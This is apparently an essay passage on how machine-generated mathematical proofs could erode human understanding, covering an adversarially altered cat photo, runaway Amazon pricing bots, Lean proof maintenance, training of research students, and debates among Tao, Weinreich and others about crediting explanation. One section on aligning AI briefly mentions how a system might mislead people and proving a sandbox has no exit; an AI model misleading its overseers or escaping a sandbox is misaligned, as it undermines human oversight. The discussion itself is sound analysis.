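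Not understanding how a system works becomes a problem when conditions change. Students at MIT altered a photograph of a cat so slightly that people saw no difference, but a Google image classifier labeled it guacamole with very high confidence. The classifier's good record on ordinary photographs had not revealed this weakness, and without a theory of how it recognized cats, nobody could say which other pictures it would misclassify.

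Systems can also go wrong together even when each works as intended. In 2011, two booksellers on Amazon used programs to price the same book. One charged 0.9983 times the other's price, and the second charged 1.27059 times the first's, so each round multiplied the price by about 1.268. At that rate, a $50 book passes $1.7 million after 44 rounds, and the actual book did reach that price. A biologist worked out the cause from a few days' prices because both rules were simple. If two opaque models had set the prices, he could have seen the same rise but not known what would stop it.

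Mathematics is better protected because a theorem does not stop being true, but the software that checks proofs does change. Yu and Jia note in *Truth Without Comprehension* (2025) that a major new version of Lean may require people to adapt old proofs before it will accept them. Someone who understands a proof can rebuild the broken part. To repair 17 million lines without comments, people would probably have to rely on a machine again.

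The best-documented loss is that things nobody understands are hard to repair, though the documented cases are mostly from outside mathematics. This loss is often worth accepting. Zittrain grants that only a pedant would refuse a life-saving drug because nobody knew how it worked. He wants people to keep track of where they rely on unexplained answers, so that researchers know which explanations to look for first.

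### Keeping people who know the field

When Gowers was about 11, he tried to prove Fermat's Last Theorem for cubes. As he reconstructs it, he wrote down the cubes and took the differences between neighbours, then the differences between those:

1, 8, 27, 64, 125

7, 19, 37, 61

12, 18, 24

6, 6

He found that taking repeated differences of consecutive nth powers always leads to a row of n!, which is 6 for cubes. He had not proved this, but when teachers later taught him difference sequences, he understood them much better for having discovered them himself. Research students learn in a similar way. *How AI is changing the nature of mathematical research* describes how they spend years on technical arguments and come to sense which approaches are promising.

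If machines solve the problems that students used to practise on, fewer people may acquire this judgement. After a generation, too few experts might remain to understand new proofs or to tell whether a machine's explanation is good. This would be the hardest loss to reverse, because experts train their successors.

The loss of understanding is so far mostly a forecast. Weinreich (2026) reports in *The crisis of AI-generated mathematics* that Jacob Tsimerman, who won a Fields Medal in July, had stopped taking graduate students because he did not know how to guarantee them a research career. This is one person's decision about the future and does not show that students understand less now. Ravi Vakil, the president of the American Mathematical Society, also worries about young mathematicians, but mainly because he thinks politicians are using AI as an excuse to cut research funding. He told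 the *Quanta* panel that he could not think of a time when technology had been disastrous for science.

Professional Go players improved after programs overtook them, which is some reason for hope. But they still had to choose their own moves in tournaments, whereas a student who asks a machine for a proof can skip the practice.

### Help with aligning other AI

Restricted AI has another drawback, which would remain even if its proofs were readable. Hubinger pointed out that a system kept from reasoning about people would be poorly suited to aligning other AI with them. Alignment research has to establish what people want, how a system might mislead them and whether they would notice, and a restricted AI would have no information about any of this.

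A restricted AI could still help with the technical part of safety research, for example by proving that a sandbox has no way out or that a small neural network is accurate. However, safety researchers need to understand such results better than most users do. Someone has to judge whether a theorem about neural networks applies to a running system, which is harder if the proof is unreadable. Nobody has built an advanced restricted AI, so how much one could contribute is debatable.

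### The case for taking the result first

Nguyen calls understanding "in some sense, a luxury". Mathematicians routinely use theorems they don't fully understand, and he sees no reason to treat verified machine proofs differently. This is a good argument for relying on the Riemann proof. But when mathematicians rely on a colleague's theorem, they can usually find someone who does understand it. Nguyen's satellite navigation example has the same weakness. Drivers can use it without expertise, but engineers know how it works and can correct it.

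Knowing that something is true also makes it easier to find out why. The best evidence is the Jacobian conjecture. Van den Essen had worked on it for decades, and he found an elementary route to a counterexample within about two months of seeing one. Before the counterexample appeared, anyone trying to prove the conjecture in three variables was trying to prove something false. An unexplained answer can therefore lead to understanding if people keep working on it.

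Yu and Jia describe a historical argument for letting machines lead: people used calculus for more than a century before anyone made it rigorous. To find the slope of x², for instance, Isaac Newton could increase x by a tiny amount o and calculate

((x + o)² − x²)/o = 2x + o.

He then dropped the o, which left 2x. He could not justify that step by modern standards, but he knew what the calculation was for and could apply it to other curves. Early users of calculus understood it without having a rigorous proof. This is nearly the reverse of the Riemann case, for which aspirin is a closer comparison.

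Later models may also explain what earlier ones proved. M. Levent Doğan, the other contributor to *Two responses*, asks why anyone should assume that AI will become extremely good at proving theorems and stay poor at everything else. Tao expects AI's explanations to improve considerably but worries that they may become too smooth. When people write proofs, readers can tell where the difficulty lies from an unusually careful lemma or an apologetic remark. A polished machine text may present hard and routine steps as equally easy, making it pleasant to read but hard to learn from.

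### Credit for digestion

Tao wants mathematicians to give less credit for being first to prove something, and more for explaining, refereeing and working results into the standard theory. He also suggests that authors should have to be able to give a clear, expert-level talk on their result before they publish it. A proof that nobody can explain should count as incomplete, even if a proof assistant has verified it. By this rule, the Riemann proof was not ready to publish in November.

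Max Weinreich, who opposes all use of AI in mathematics, doubts that digesting results can replace discovering them. He thinks that checking a flood of machine papers sounds boring, and that companies will soon automate that too. He also notes that Tao's account of the Jacobian counterexample itself reported ideas Tao got from AI. Weinreich compares this to a novice who plays two chess grandmasters at once and is sure to win one game or draw both, just by relaying each one's moves to the other.

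The comparison seems unfair to Tao's readers, who can use his account to predict how the map behaves, wherever the ideas came from. But it does expose a weakness in the proposal, because if AI can write the explanation, a good explanation no longer shows that its author understands the result. A talk is a better test, especially if the audience can ask what would happen under different assumptions. Weinreich's own, similar suggestion is that anyone who shows an author's level of understanding of a paper, even after publication, could become one of its co-owners.

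Either change would require universities and journals to reward something they have mostly neglected. In *Align AI and Mathematics—to Something Else*, Pachter (2026) replied to the Fields medallists that the mathematical community's own goals do not seem aligned with understanding either. Doğan objects specifically that departments count papers, and says the declaration missed a chance to demand that they stop. Cohn agrees that mathematicians get less credit for polishing a discovery than for making it, even when they understand it better than the discoverer did. He expects this to change, perhaps quickly.
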